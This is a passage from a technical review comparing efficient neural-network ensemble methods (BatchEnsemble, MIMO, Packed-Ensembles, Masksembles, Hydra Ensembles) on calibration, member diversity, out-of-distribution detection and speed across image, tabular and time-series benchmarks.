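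Wen and colleagues also showed that one shared matrix can serve different purposes. They divided ImageNet into 100 tasks of ten classes, trained the shared weights of a 50-layer ResNet on the first task only, and then froze them. For each later task they trained only new vectors r and s and a new final classifier. This was consistently more accurate than adjusting only the normalisation layers, even when they widened the network used for that comparison to have the same number of parameters. On CIFAR-100, divided into 20 tasks, the method was about as accurate as one that adds new units for every task. The separate classifiers contributed to these results, so the experiments don't test the vectors alone. Training on different tasks also encourages members to differ, whereas in an ordinary BatchEnsemble all members minimise the same loss on the same data, and nothing in that loss rewards differences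 between them.

An experiment in the appendix of Zamyatin and colleagues also suggests that a shortage of parameters isn't the main problem. They gave each member a rank-one change to every 3 × 3 filter instead of rescaling whole channels. Each change takes six numbers, so four members need 9 + 4 × 6 = 33 numbers per filter, almost as many as the 36 in four separate filters. At the highest severity of CIFAR-10-C, this raised the mutual information from 0.008 to 0.039, still far below the deep ensemble's 0.176. The ECE improved from 0.308 to 0.275, but accuracy fell from 54.7% to 52.1%. The members had nearly as many parameters as separate networks but were still much more alike, so the cause must lie at least partly in their initialization or training.

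### Where the members started

Wen and colleagues wrote that they set the entries of r and s to random signs. Zamyatin and colleagues drew them from a Gaussian with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5, which they describe as following the original implementation. The expected cosine similarity between two members' initial weights in a large layer is easy to calculate. For a Gaussian with mean 1 and standard deviation σ it is

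1 / (1 + σ²)²

This gives 0.64 with σ = 0.5, 0.98 with σ = 0.1, and 0 with random signs. The members in the digit experiment therefore began much closer together than those of a BatchEnsemble with random signs.

However, a starting value of 0.64 can't by itself explain a final value near 1, so the members must have moved closer together during training. In their survey, Gillis and Trappenberg attribute this to the gradient that all members share, which they say overwhelms rank-one changes that are small compared with the shared weights. They don't test this in a separate experiment. The changes also aren't small at the start, since with σ = 0.5 the factor multiplying each shared weight has a standard deviation of 0.75. If their explanation is right, training must first shrink the changes.

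Random signs may make this merging harder. Gradient descent has to move entries of two members' vectors through zero to make members with opposite signs alike, and at zero the corresponding input or output contributes nothing to the layer. Fredsgaard and Schmidt's comparison on CIFAR-10 fits this idea, since random signs gave about four times the mutual information of the Gaussian initialization that Zamyatin's group used. So the digit experiment shows that members can merge, but it doesn't test the version of BatchEnsemble that the 2020 paper describes.

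### Tables and time series

Blørstad and colleagues used random signs and ten members. They trained small networks with two hidden layers for 500 epochs on five tabular datasets, which ranged in size from 442 diabetes patients to 48,842 people in a census.

The shifted tests use two features chosen with a simple linear model. Every row with a value in the lowest or highest 2.5% of either feature goes into the test set. If the features are independent, this moves 1 − 0.95² = 9.75% of the rows. The test set holds 20% of the data, so about half of its rows are ordinary. The networks have to extrapolate only on the other half, in one or two features.

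The shift had the greatest effect on the California house-price regression task. Each member predicts a mean and a noise variance, and the epistemic variance is the variance of the members' means.

| | Error (RMSE), ordinary test | Error, shifted test | Epistemic variance, ordinary | Epistemic variance, shifted | Noise variance, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | about 0.10 | 0.54 | – | – | 0.044 |
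| Dropout | about 0.10 | 0.54 | 0.013 | 0.176 | 0.050 |
| BatchEnsemble | 0.097 | 0.18 | 0.001 | 0.073 | 0.038 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.097 | 0.18 | 0.001 | 0.386 | 0.031 |

The researchers scaled the data to between 0 and 1. If they also scaled the house prices, a model that always predicted 0.5 would have an error of at most 0.5, so the single network and dropout must have extrapolated wildly on some rows.

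BatchEnsemble and the deep ensemble reached the same error in different ways. As with the Brier score, the members' average squared error equals the ensemble's squared error plus the variance between members. For BatchEnsemble this is 0.18² + 0.073, or about 0.105, which gives a typical member error of 0.32. The same calculation for the deep ensemble gives 0.65, so its members were individually much worse, but their mistakes largely cancelled out. BatchEnsemble's members were more accurate individually and differed less, perhaps because sharing weights limited how wildly each could extrapolate. A smaller spread between members therefore isn't necessarily a defect.

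Despite its large errors, the single network had the best calibration scores on the California data, both with and without the shift. These scores depend only on how often the true value falls inside a prediction interval, not on how far outside it falls, so a network can score well while being badly wrong about a few houses. On the unshifted data, all the methods overestimated their uncertainty, and the epistemic variance of the ensembles and dropout widened their intervals further. The NLL does penalise large misses, and the deep ensemble had the best NLL, closely followed by BatchEnsemble.

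The shift was a weaker test on the other tabular datasets. On the diabetes data, epistemic variance barely changed under shift for any method. On the census and breast cancer data, total uncertainty fell for every method, so the extreme rows may have been easier to classify than the ordinary ones. BatchEnsemble had the best ECE, NLL and Brier score on the shifted census data even though its mutual information was the lowest (0.009, against 0.022 for dropout and 0.031 for the deep ensemble). On the speech sounds data, where uncertainty rose, mutual information grew from 0.009 to 0.026 for BatchEnsemble and from 0.007 to 0.017 for the deep ensemble. These two methods had the best ECE and Brier scores on that data.

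For time series, Blørstad and colleagues built BatchEnsemble into a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a network that reads a sequence step by step and carries a hidden state from each step to the next. Their variant, GRUBE, keeps a separate hidden state for every member. With one row per member, the calculation at time t is

Fₜ = σ((([Xₜ, Hₜ₋₁] ∘ R_f) W_f) ∘ S_f + B_f)

Zₜ = σ((([Xₜ, Hₜ₋₁] ∘ R_z) W_z) ∘ S_z + B_z)

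H̃ₜ = tanh((([Xₜ, Fₜ ∘ Hₜ₋₁] ∘ R_h) W_h) ∘ S_h + B_h)

Hₜ = (1 − Zₜ) ∘ Hₜ₋₁ + Zₜ ∘ H̃ₜ

σ is the sigmoid function, which maps numbers to between 0 and 1. X holds copies of the current input, and H holds the members' hidden states. F controls how much of the old state enters the proposed new state H̃, and Z controls how much H̃ replaces the old state. All members share the three W matrices, but each member has its own rows in R, S and B. Small differences between members can build up over many steps because each state feeds into the next.

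The researchers forecast five steps ahead from the previous twelve, using 397 months of US electricity production and 3,650 days of minimum temperatures in Melbourne. To carry uncertainty forward, each member drew a random value from its own prediction and used it as the next input. GRUBE had the lowest error and NLL on both series, with 10,790 weights compared with 55,380 for the deep ensemble, but the deep ensemble was better calibrated on temperature. The test data came later in the same series as the training data, so the only distribution shift was any drift over time. The electricity test covered only about 80 months.

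### Why sharing weights can help on tables

Gorishniy and colleagues give the most detailed account of why BatchEnsemble works on tabular data. Their model, TabM, is a simple fully connected network with 32 ensemble members. They developed it in steps, comparing each version on 46 datasets.

The researchers first trained 32 separate networks, stopping each when its own validation score was best. Results improved when they trained 32 independent networks side by side and stopped when the averaged prediction was best. Replacing the independent weights with ordinary BatchEnsemble improved results again. The researchers conclude that sharing weights, besides saving memory, acts as regularisation, a constraint that keeps a network from fitting chance patterns in the training data.

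They also examined the members individually on four datasets, after switching off dropout and weight decay and continuing training past the best point. Each member looked overfitted compared with an ordinary network, but the average of all 32 generalised much better. This is strong evidence that the members differed, because averaging identical predictions would have changed nothing. Across the full collection of datasets, even the best single member was no better than an ordinary network.

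Adding too many members made the results worse, although larger networks could use more of them. Gorishniy and colleagues suggest that only a limited number can usefully share one set of weights. An ordinary network did have some spare capacity, since about 29% of its units never became active on a sample of training data, compared with 14% in a network with 32 members.

Nine of the 46 datasets have realistic test splits, such as earlier data for training and later data for testing, which introduce some natural shift. TabM remained the best deep-learning model on these. But without a calibration test, these results explain only why the members can be useful together.

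### Convolutions, size, training length or starting values

Blørstad and colleagues suggest that convolutions cause the poor results on images, because a convolution already reuses its weights across the whole image. They acknowledge that this can't explain why the members of a fully connected network merged on handwritten digits. The explanation also fits poorly with the 2020 results, in which BatchEnsemble's members were more diverse than dropout samples in a convolutional network.

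Zamyatin and colleagues attribute most of their disagreement with the 2020 paper to scale, since Wen and colleagues used a wider and deeper network and trained it for longer. Network size is an unconvincing explanation, because the 2026 network was shallower but larger. It had 18 layers and 11.17 million weights. An ordinary 32-layer ResNet for CIFAR has about 0.46 million, and quadrupling its filters, as Wen and colleagues did, gives roughly 7.4 million. Size relative to the amount of data doesn't explain the results either. BatchEnsemble did well on the California data, where the networks had fewer than 4,000 weights for about 16,500 training rows, and badly on CIFAR-10, where the network had over 200 weights per training image.

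The same paper states that the 2020 study did not analyse differences between the members' functions. This is a mistake, because Wen and colleagues measured disagreement between members and plotted the entropy of the predictions on unfamiliar images. They did not compare the members' weights.

Training length is easier to test. Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) benchmarked 23 uncertainty methods with their software package, *probly*. They trained an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs with ten BatchEnsemble members. BatchEnsemble had an AUROC of 0.875 for detecting unfamiliar images that resemble CIFAR-10, compared with 0.872 for one network and 0.901 for a deep ensemble. It also did about as well as one network at deciding which predictions to withhold. Using more than twice as many epochs and members therefore made little difference, although the benchmark did not test calibration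 on corrupted images.

Hofman and colleagues used the same Gaussian starting values as Zamyatin's group, which points to the remaining explanation.

| Study | Data | Starting values of r and s | Epochs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | CIFAR images | Random signs, according to the paper | 375 | More diverse than dropout |
| Zamyatin and colleagues | CIFAR-10 and digits | Gaussian, 0.5 | 75 or fewer | Close to one network |
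| Hofman and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | Gaussian, 0.5 | 200 | Close to one network |
| Blørstad and colleagues | Tables | Random signs | 500 | Close to a deep ensemble |
| Fredsgaard and Schmidt | CIFAR-10 | Random signs | About 40 | Diverse, and much better than with the Gaussian |

Differences in starting values explain these results better than convolutions, size or training length do. Fredsgaard and Schmidt's comparison is the most useful because they varied the starting values on the same task, and random signs produced diverse members even in a short run.

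The 2020 results may not have come from random signs, since the code and the paper appear to differ. With the Gaussian, Fredsgaard and Schmidt also measured a mutual information of 0.026 on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, 13 times the 0.002 that Zamyatin and colleagues measured. Early stopping may explain the gap, if it ended Fredsgaard and Schmidt's Gaussian runs before the members had fully merged. TabM's best version starts every scaling vector except the first at exactly 1, so tabular networks evidently need less initial variety. None of these studies ran the obvious experiment of repeating the ResNet-18 and digit tests with random signs and nothing else changed.

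### Small disagreements can still rank inputs

Near-identical members can still be useful for detecting unfamiliar inputs. Hofman and colleagues ranked images by mutual information alone and measured how well this separated CIFAR-10 from other datasets. On house numbers, BatchEnsemble's AUROC was 0.926, compared with 0.948 for a deep ensemble and 0.898 for dropout. On textures, the scores were 0.906, 0.930 and 0.865 respectively. If the members' differences had been pure noise, the AUROC would have been about 0.5, as it was for an ensemble whose members shared everything except the final layer, which scored 0.502 on house numbers.

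AUROC depends only on how images are ranked, so even tiny values of mutual information can score well. In the experiments of Zamyatin and colleagues, BatchEnsemble's mutual information rose from 0.002 on familiar images to 0.010 on house numbers. Slight variations of a single network could produce this pattern, because a small change in the weights alters the probabilities most when the network is undecided between classes. Mutual information would then rank images much as the single network's entropy does, which would explain why BatchEnsemble detects unfamiliar images about as well as one network. Calibration also requires the members to disagree enough to lower confidence to the level of accuracy.

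## MIMO, Packed-Ensembles and Masksembles: several subnetworks inside one network

BatchEnsemble's members can become too similar because they all use the same weight matrices. Giving each member its own part of the network could keep them different, and large networks seem to have room for this. Havasi and colleagues cite research which found that pruning can remove 70–80% of a network's connections without harming its accuracy. If one predictor needs only 20–30% of the connections, three or four could fit into a single network.

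MIMO learns how to divide the network into subnetworks during training. Packed-Ensembles fixes the division in advance, while Masksembles gives each member a fixed set of units that can partly overlap with other members' sets.

### MIMO: several images in, several predictions out

MIMO stands for multi-input multi-output. The network takes M images at once and makes M predictions, one for each image. With three CIFAR-10 images, the first layer receives nine colour channels instead of three, and the last layer has three sets of ten outputs. The layers in between stay as they were. During training, the M images are independent random draws from the training set, and the loss adds up the negative log-likelihoods of the M predictions:

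L = E[−Σₘ log p(yₘ | x₁, …, x_M)] + R(θ)

where R(θ) is the usual penalty on large weights. To classify a new image x, the user enters M copies of it and averages the outputs:

p(y | x) = (1/M) Σₘ pₘ(y | x, …, x)

Suppose the three training images show a dog, a lorry and a frog. The first output has to predict "dog", and the lorry and frog images carry no information about that label because the images are drawn independently. Any influence they have on the first output is noise that raises the loss, so training suppresses it. The other outputs likewise come to depend only on their own images. Because each output ignores the other two inputs, the network can also handle three copies of one image at test time, even though it almost never meets that combination in training.

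On a Wide ResNet 28-10, using three subnetworks raises the number of weights from 36.479 to 36.492 million and the arithmetic per prediction from 10.559 to 10.561 billion operations. Nearly all the new weights belong to the two extra sets of outputs. A single forward pass, which produces all three predictions, took 0.639 milliseconds per image on a TPU core, compared with 0.632 for the ordinary network and 2.536 for an ensemble of four networks.

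Havasi and colleagues trained MIMO on CIFAR for 250 epochs instead of 200 and used every example four times in each batch. This amounts to 1,000 epochs' worth of passes, compared with 200 for a single network and 800 for four separate networks. They describe the computation needed for training as comparable to an ensemble's. Repeating the examples usually improved results only slightly, so a user could skip it and avoid most of this computation, but the published scores were obtained with it.

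### Why output heads on a shared body stay alike

Havasi and colleagues tested a simpler design that takes in one image and shares the whole body of the network among M separate output layers, or heads. The heads made nearly identical predictions on all the test images.

The heads all receive the same features and are trained on the same labels. Each head is a single linear layer followed by a softmax, and for given features its loss is a convex function of its weights. With weight decay, the loss has exactly one minimum, so the heads converge to the same weights whatever their initial values. The loss of a whole network, by contrast, has many low regions.

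Hofman and colleagues used a version of this design as a baseline, with ten linear heads on one shared body. This ensemble's mutual information separated images of house numbers from CIFAR-10 images no better than chance.

TreeNet is a compromise in which members share the first two of the network's three groups of layers and each have their own copy of the last. Its members differed more than the heads did, but their predictions were still clearly correlated, and each prediction took about 1.5 times as much computation as with a single network. Gillis and Trappenberg describe the depth of the branching point as a way to adjust diversity. Earlier branching leaves more layers in which members can differ but takes more computation.

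### Evidence that the subnetworks separate

To find out whether MIMO really divides the network, Havasi and colleagues measured how each unit responds to each image. With two images, the part of a unit's response that is due to the first is

V₁ = E over x₂ [Var over x₁ of a(x₁, x₂)]

where a is the unit's value before the activation function. V₂ is the same with the images swapped. If V₁ is large and V₂ is close to zero, the unit belongs to the first subnetwork. In a Wide ResNet 28-10 with 8,190 such units, almost all responded to only one of the images. The same was true with three images, so the subnetworks hardly share any units even though nothing in the architecture separates them.

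Havasi and colleagues also repeated part of Fort and colleagues' study on a small network with three convolutional layers. The three MIMO subnetworks reached separate low-loss regions, as separately trained networks do, while the heads on a shared body all reached the same one. On the Wide ResNet, MIMO's predictions matched those of separately trained networks in both disagreement and Kullback-Leibler divergence. BatchEnsemble's and TreeNet's predictions were less diverse. Unlike Fort and colleagues, Havasi and colleagues did not divide disagreement by the error rate. MIMO's subnetworks are individually weaker than full networks, so some of their disagreement may come from extra mistakes.

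### MIMO on corrupted CIFAR images

The next table gives results on corrupted images for the Wide ResNet 28-10. MIMO, TreeNet and the separate heads have three members each, and the others have four. The narrow networks have half the usual number of filters.

| | CIFAR-10-C accuracy | CIFAR-10-C NLL | CIFAR-10-C ECE | CIFAR-100-C accuracy | CIFAR-100-C NLL | CIFAR-100-C ECE | Time per image (ms) |
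|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 76.1% | 1.050 | 0.153 | 51.4% | 2.700 | 0.239 | 0.632 |
| Separate heads | 76.6% | 0.969 | 0.144 | 52.1% | 2.339 | 0.156 | 0.636 |
| MIMO | 76.6% | 0.927 | 0.112 | 53.7% | 2.284 | 0.129 | 0.639 |
| TreeNet | 75.5% | 0.969 | 0.137 | 53.5% | 2.295 | 0.176 | 0.961 |
| BatchEnsemble | 77.5% | 1.020 | 0.129 | 54.1% | 2.490 | 0.191 | 2.552 |
| Four narrow networks | 77.2% | 0.840 | 0.089 | 53.7% | 2.190 | 0.111 | 0.823 |
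| Deep ensemble | 77.9% | 0.810 | 0.087 | 54.1% | 2.270 | 0.138 | 2.536 |

On CIFAR-10-C, MIMO achieves about three fifths of the deep ensemble's improvement in ECE, and on CIFAR-100-C it is slightly better calibrated than the ensemble. It is better calibrated than BatchEnsemble on both datasets and takes a quarter of the time per image.

Havasi and colleagues conclude that MIMO's robustness comes from averaging diverse predictions. The CIFAR-10-C results support this, since the nearly identical heads improved ECE by only 0.009, compared with 0.041 for MIMO. But on CIFAR-100-C, the heads lowered ECE from 0.239 to 0.156, three quarters of MIMO's gain. Averaging such similar heads cannot have contributed much to that improvement. TreeNet's members differed more than the heads, yet TreeNet was worse calibrated. The heads trained for 50 more epochs than the single network, and summing three losses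 changes the balance between fitting the data and penalizing large weights. Either could affect confidence, and the experiments don't isolate the cause.

The four narrow networks also match or beat MIMO's accuracy on both sets of corrupted images and have better NLL and ECE, but they take 29% more time per prediction.

### Running out of capacity

Each subnetwork gets weaker as M grows, because more subnetworks share the same units. On CIFAR, the averaged prediction was best with two to four subnetworks, and its accuracy peaked at a smaller M than its log-likelihood did. In a regression problem with 64 training points, Havasi and colleagues found that adding subnetworks raised the bias slightly but reduced the variance of the average by more, so the total error fell. They also found that stronger weight penalties, which limit how much a network can represent, hurt MIMO's performance more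 than an ordinary network's, especially at the largest M.

A 50-layer ResNet did not have enough capacity for even two independent subnetworks on ImageNet. Havasi and colleagues therefore made the second input the same image as the first with probability ρ during training, and drew it independently otherwise. When the two inputs match, features of one image help both outputs, so the subnetworks can share some computation. Accuracy varied between roughly 74% and 77% depending on ρ, compared with 76.1% for a single network. They used ρ = 0.6.

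In exchange, the members lose some of their independence. At ρ = 1 the inputs are always identical, nothing encourages the outputs to use different features, and MIMO becomes much like separate heads on a shared body. These are the results on ImageNet-C:

| | Accuracy | NLL | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 40.5% | 3.200 | 0.105 |
| Separate heads, three | 40.6% | 3.250 | 0.122 |
| MIMO, two subnetworks | 43.3% | 3.030 | 0.106 |
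| TreeNet, two branches | 42.4% | 3.052 | 0.073 |
| BatchEnsemble, four members | 41.8% | 3.180 | 0.110 |
| Deep ensemble, four networks | 42.1% | 2.990 | 0.051 |
| One network, double width | 45.0% | 3.100 | 0.150 |
| MIMO, double width | 45.8% | 3.048 | 0.147 |

MIMO is more accurate than the deep ensemble but no better calibrated than a single network, while the ensemble halves the single network's ECE. The paper's abstract says MIMO improves calibration error on corrupted ImageNet images, but these figures do not support that claim. Doubling the width barely helped, but the wide version also used ρ = 0.6, so the result does not show whether a larger network could hold two fully independent subnetworks.

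MIMO showed the same pattern under other kinds of shift. On ImageNetV2, a newly collected test set for the same classes, it raised accuracy from 64.4% for a single network to 65.7%, but the ECE also rose, from 0.074 to 0.084. On ImageNet-A, which contains photographs that ordinary classifiers get wrong, accuracy rose from 0.7% to 1.4% and the ECE from 0.425 to 0.432.

### Packed-Ensembles: fixed walls between the members

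Laurent, Lafage and colleagues (2022), in *Packed-Ensembles for Efficient Uncertainty Estimation*, run several small networks together as one. They use grouped convolutions, which split a layer's channels into groups and compute each output channel only from the input channels in its group. If the groups stay separate from the first layer to the last, each is an independent network. An ordinary convolution at the start gives them all the same image.

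The design has three settings. M is the number of subnetworks. The factor α widens the whole network before the split, so each subnetwork is α/M times as wide as the original. The third setting, γ, splits each subnetwork's layers into further groups to save more weights. For a layer with C input channels, C′ output channels and s × s filters, the number of weights is

M × (αC/M) × (αC′/M) × s² / γ = (α² / (Mγ)) × C C′ s²

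The original layer has C C′ s² weights, so the relative size is α²/(Mγ). For (α, M, γ) = (2, 4, 1), this is 4/4 = 1. For example, a layer with 64 input channels, 64 output channels and 3 × 3 filters has 36,864 weights. Doubling the width gives 128 input and 128 output channels, which are split into four groups of 32, for a total of 4 × 32 × 32 × 9 = 36,864 weights. Setting γ = 2 halves this to 18,432. With α = M and γ = 1, every subnetwork is as large as the original, which gives a full deep ensemble.

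At (2, 4, 1), each Packed-Ensembles subnetwork has half the original width, like the four narrow networks in Havasi and colleagues' comparison, so the model is essentially that ensemble in a single network.

In practice γ removes fewer weights than the formula implies, because Laurent and colleagues do not apply it to the first layer of each block and keep at least 64 channels in every group. A 50-layer ResNet for CIFAR-10 shrank from 23.5 to 14.6 million weights at (2, 4, 2), a reduction of 38% instead of the 50% the formula gives.

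### Identical and different members compared

The subnetworks of a Packed-Ensemble all train on the same batches, so Laurent and colleagues tested what makes them differ. They varied the starting weights, the composition of the batches, and the rounding differences that arise when a graphics processor adds numbers in an unpredictable order. The four subnetworks stayed identical when all three sources of variation were removed, but any one source was enough to make them differ. On CIFAR-100 with an 18-layer ResNet, rounding differences alone gave a mutual information of 0.195, and different starting weights gave 0.201. On images of house numbers, the values were 0.400 and 0.439. Members that share no weights evidently become different easily, while BatchEnsemble's members can become similar even from different starting weights.

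The same experiment measures what averaging adds, because the network with identical members has the same architecture and training as the others. For the 50-layer ResNet, accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-100 images was 77.6% with identical members and about 81% with different ones, and ECE fell from 0.083 to about 0.02. This is cleaner evidence that diversity improves calibration than the comparison between MIMO and separate heads, but it does not cover shifted images.

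An ensemble of identical members predicts exactly what one narrow subnetwork would, so its results show how much accuracy is lost by making the members narrow. With the 50-layer ResNet, it was only 0.7 percentage points less accurate than a full-width network (77.6% against 78.3%), but with the 18-layer ResNet it was 3.4 points less accurate (71.7% against 75.1%). Accordingly, the Packed-Ensemble matched the deep ensemble on CIFAR-100 with the 50-layer ResNet (81.2% accuracy and an ECE of 0.020, against 80.9% and 0.026) but fell behind it with the 18-layer ResNet (76.4% and 0.041, against 78.2% and 0.018).

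Grouped convolutions alone don't explain these results. Laurent and colleagues trained a ResNeXt-50, a network of similar size whose groups rejoin within each block. On CIFAR-10 its ECE was 0.071, compared with 0.009 for the Packed-Ensemble. But its accuracy was also unusually low (90.4% against 96.0%), so the training settings may not have suited it.

### Packed-Ensembles on shifted data

On CIFAR-100-C, Packed-Ensembles had the highest accuracy and the lowest ECE of the methods that Laurent and colleagues compared. They also tested 50-layer ResNets on ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet classes. All the ensembles had four members, and the Packed-Ensemble used α = 3 to give its members more capacity. By the formula, this makes it about 9/4 as large as a single network. It had 59.1 million weights, compared with 25.6 million for the single network.

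| | ECE, ordinary images | ImageNet-R accuracy | ImageNet-R NLL | ImageNet-R ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchEnsemble | 0.035 | 21.0% | 6.148 | 0.165 |
| One network | 0.121 | 23.5% | 5.187 | 0.082 |
| MIMO | 0.147 | 23.4% | 5.115 | 0.059 |
| Packed-Ensembles | 0.180 | 23.8% | 4.978 | 0.022 |
| Masksembles | 0.209 | 21.2% | 5.139 | 0.011 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.233 | 24.9% | 4.879 | 0.018 |

ECE is very low on ImageNet-R, but the models rank in almost exactly the reverse of their order on ordinary images, probably because most of them are underconfident on ordinary images. The deep ensemble was more accurate there than the single network, and averaging cannot raise confidence above the members' average, so its higher ECE (0.233 against 0.121) suggests that its confidence was too low. When accuracy falls from nearly 80% on ordinary images to under 25% on ImageNet-R, an underconfident model's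 confidence happens to be about right. Similarly, a deep ensemble on CIFAR-100 had a higher ECE than one network (0.229 against 0.156) after training that mixed images together and softened the labels.

NLL is a better guide, although it also depends on accuracy. On ImageNet-R, Packed-Ensembles achieved about two thirds of the deep ensemble's improvement in NLL over a single network. With a network four times as wide, they achieved 85% of it, lowering NLL from 5.190 to 4.848, compared with 4.789 for the deep ensemble. Setting α = 2 kept the wider Packed-Ensemble about the same size as one network. This again suggests that the method works best in networks with spare capacity. Laurent and colleagues say that Packed-Ensembles improved on deep ensembles under distribution shift on ImageNet, but this is true only of ECE with the wider network. The deep ensemble had better accuracy and NLL at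 both widths.

The table is not a fair test of MIMO, which Laurent and colleagues list with ρ = 1. If they use ρ as Havasi and colleagues do, the subnetworks always received the same image in training, so they could fit the data without becoming independent. That would explain why MIMO's results in this study are close to those of a single network.

### Measured speed

At (2, 4, 1), a Packed-Ensemble needs about the same arithmetic as one network, but it runs more slowly because current software handles grouped convolutions inefficiently. Laurent and colleagues timed a 50-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100 with one graphics card, using 32-bit and 16-bit numbers:

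| | Training, 32-bit (s per epoch) | Images per second, 32-bit | Training, 16-bit (s per epoch) | Images per second, 16-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 37 | 3,709 | 22 | 5,718 |
| MIMO | 38 | 3,574 | 24 | 5,649 |
| BatchEnsemble | 59 | 1,809 | 54 | 1,916 |
| Packed-Ensembles (2, 4, 1) | 180 | 1,381 | 51 | 3,406 |
| Deep ensemble | 145 | 1,001 | 85 | 1,609 |

With 32-bit numbers, the Packed-Ensemble took longer to train than a deep ensemble of four separate networks and predicted only 38% faster. With 16-bit numbers, it predicted about twice as fast as the deep ensemble but took 1.7 times as long as a single network. Setting γ = 2 made little difference to speed, so the main benefit of that setting is a smaller network.

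Packed-Ensembles is easy to apply to an existing architecture. *Torch-Uncertainty* (2025), which presents a software library for uncertainty estimation, includes a tutorial that replaces every convolutional and linear layer of an image classifier with a packed version.

### Masksembles: adjustable overlap

Monte Carlo dropout draws a new random mask for every pass. *Masksembles for Uncertainty Estimation* (Durasov, Bagautdinov and colleagues, 2020) instead uses a small set of masks drawn before training and kept fixed. Each training example goes through the network with one of these masks, chosen at random. At test time, Masksembles runs the network once per mask and averages the predictions.

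Durasov and colleagues argue that dropout's predictions are too similar because its masks change at every step, so each unit has to work with every possible combination of the others. With fixed masks, the units in one mask can adapt to each other.

A scale S controls the overlap. Each mask keeps K units out of a layer of K × S. A unit therefore has a 1/S chance of being in a given mask, and two masks share K/S units on average. Together they cover 2K − K/S units, so the shared fraction is approximately

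overlap = (K/S) / (2K − K/S) = 1 / (2S − 1)

With K = 50 and S = 2, the layer has 100 units. Two masks share about 25 of them and together cover about 75, so the overlap is one third. Members share a smaller fraction of their weights than of their units, because a member uses a weight only if it keeps both units that the weight connects. If successive layers have independent masks, two members with S = 2 have half of their units in common but only a quarter of their weights.

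At S = 1, every mask keeps every unit, so all the members are the same network. As S grows, the overlap between masks approaches zero and the members become separate networks, as in a deep ensemble. If the number of masks grows without limit instead, training uses each mask only once, which is ordinary dropout with a rate of 1 − 1/S. The procedure draws masks at random, so some overlap remains at any moderate S, although Gillis and Trappenberg describe the masks as complementary.

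Lower overlap leaves each member with fewer units, which makes it weaker, unless the whole network grows to keep each member the same size.

### How overlap affects calibration

Durasov and colleagues tested both options with four masks. On CIFAR-10-C, they fixed the total size of a Wide ResNet 16-4 and varied S. ECE improved consistently as the overlap fell, and at the largest S it was close to that of a four-network ensemble. When they fixed the size of each member and let the network grow, accuracy, ECE and OOD detection on house numbers all moved gradually from the single network's level towards the ensemble's.

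Their preferred CIFAR-10 model was 2.3 times as large as one network, compared with four times for the ensemble. On corrupted images it performed about as well as the ensemble and consistently better than dropout with a tuned rate. It took 16 minutes to train, compared with 10 for one network and 40 for the ensemble.

On ImageNet, they kept a 50-layer ResNet at its original size. On ordinary images, the results were:

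| | Overlap | Accuracy | ECE | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 1.0 | 71% | 0.07 | 50 hours |
| Masksembles | 0.7 | 72% | 0.03 | 55 hours |
| Masksembles | 0.3 | 71% | 0.02 | 60 hours |
| Masksembles | 0.2 | 70% | 0.02 | 70 hours |
| Dropout | – | 69% | 0.03 | 80 hours |
| Deep ensemble | – | 74% | 0.02 | 200 hours |

Most of the improvement in ECE comes with the first reduction in overlap. Further reductions lower accuracy but hardly change calibration. On corrupted ImageNet images, calibration was similar to the ensemble's at S = 2 and above (an overlap of one third or less). Masksembles can therefore match an ensemble's calibration under shift within the size of one network, but not its accuracy.

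Laurent and colleagues' results confirm the loss of accuracy on harder tasks. With four masks and S = 2, Masksembles matched the single 18-layer ResNet's 94.0% on CIFAR-10 and reduced its ECE from 0.035 to 0.009. But on CIFAR-100 with a Wide ResNet, accuracy fell from 80.3% to 74.4%, and on ImageNet it fell from 77.8% to 73.6%. (Their ImageNet-R figures for Masksembles in the wider network are doubtful, since five values are identical to those for BatchEnsemble, probably through a copying error.)

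Like dropout, Masksembles needs one forward pass per member. In Laurent and colleagues' implementation, a four-member Masksembles version of the 18-layer ResNet took 2.22 billion multiply-add operations, compared with 0.56 billion for a single network and 0.48 billion for a Packed-Ensemble.

### Successors for pretrained models

MIMO, Packed-Ensembles and Masksembles all require training the divided network from scratch, which is impractical for a large pretrained model. *Ensembling Pruned Attention Heads For Uncertainty-Aware Efficient Transformers* (Gabetni, Curci and colleagues, 2025) proposes Hydra Ensembles, which start from a pretrained transformer instead. Each layer of a transformer contains several attention heads, which work in parallel and combine information from different parts of the input. The method makes three copies of the transformer, removes different heads from each,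 usually fine-tunes the copies separately, and then merges them into one network. Grouped layers keep the copies' attention heads separate, while the other large layers use the average of the copies' weights. With 16-bit numbers, predictions took 1.07 times as long as with one model.

Gabetni and colleagues compared the methods on ImageNet using ViT-B/16, a vision transformer with 12 heads per layer. Packed-Ensembles did worse than a single model, with 79.2% accuracy against 80.7% and an NLL of 0.78 against 0.71. Gabetni and colleagues attribute this kind of weakness to the reduced capacity of each member. MIMO nearly matched the single model. Hydra Ensembles had slightly higher accuracy than the single model (80.9–81.2%) but a worse NLL (0.74–0.75). The deep ensemble was better than Hydra Ensembles on both measures, with 82.2% accuracy and an NLL of 0.65. The ECE was 0.01 for all of these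 models, so the pretrained transformer had little calibration error to correct on ordinary images.

Hydra Ensembles did best at detecting OOD inputs, with an average AUROC of 0.863, compared with 0.855 for the deep ensemble and 0.844 for a single model. Most of this gain seems to come from the choice of heads. A single pruned network with well-chosen heads reached 0.857, and on CIFAR-100 it did slightly better than the ensemble (0.898 against 0.894). The selection accounts for how heads affect OOD detection, so it needs suitable validation data.

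Careless pruning can make calibration much worse. Gabetni and colleagues prove, under certain assumptions about the loss, that pruning harms a model more on noisy data than on clean data. They also pruned a CLIP model, which classifies images by matching them to text descriptions, and tested it on nine datasets without further training. Removing two of the 12 heads per layer by a standard importance score cut average accuracy from 73.7% to 60.8% and raised the ECE from 8.7% to 13.8%. Hydra Ensembles with chosen heads lowered the ECE to 3.5%. However, temperature scaling fitted only on ImageNet lowered it to 4.0%, so most of the original error was a general miscalibration that a single temperature could correct.

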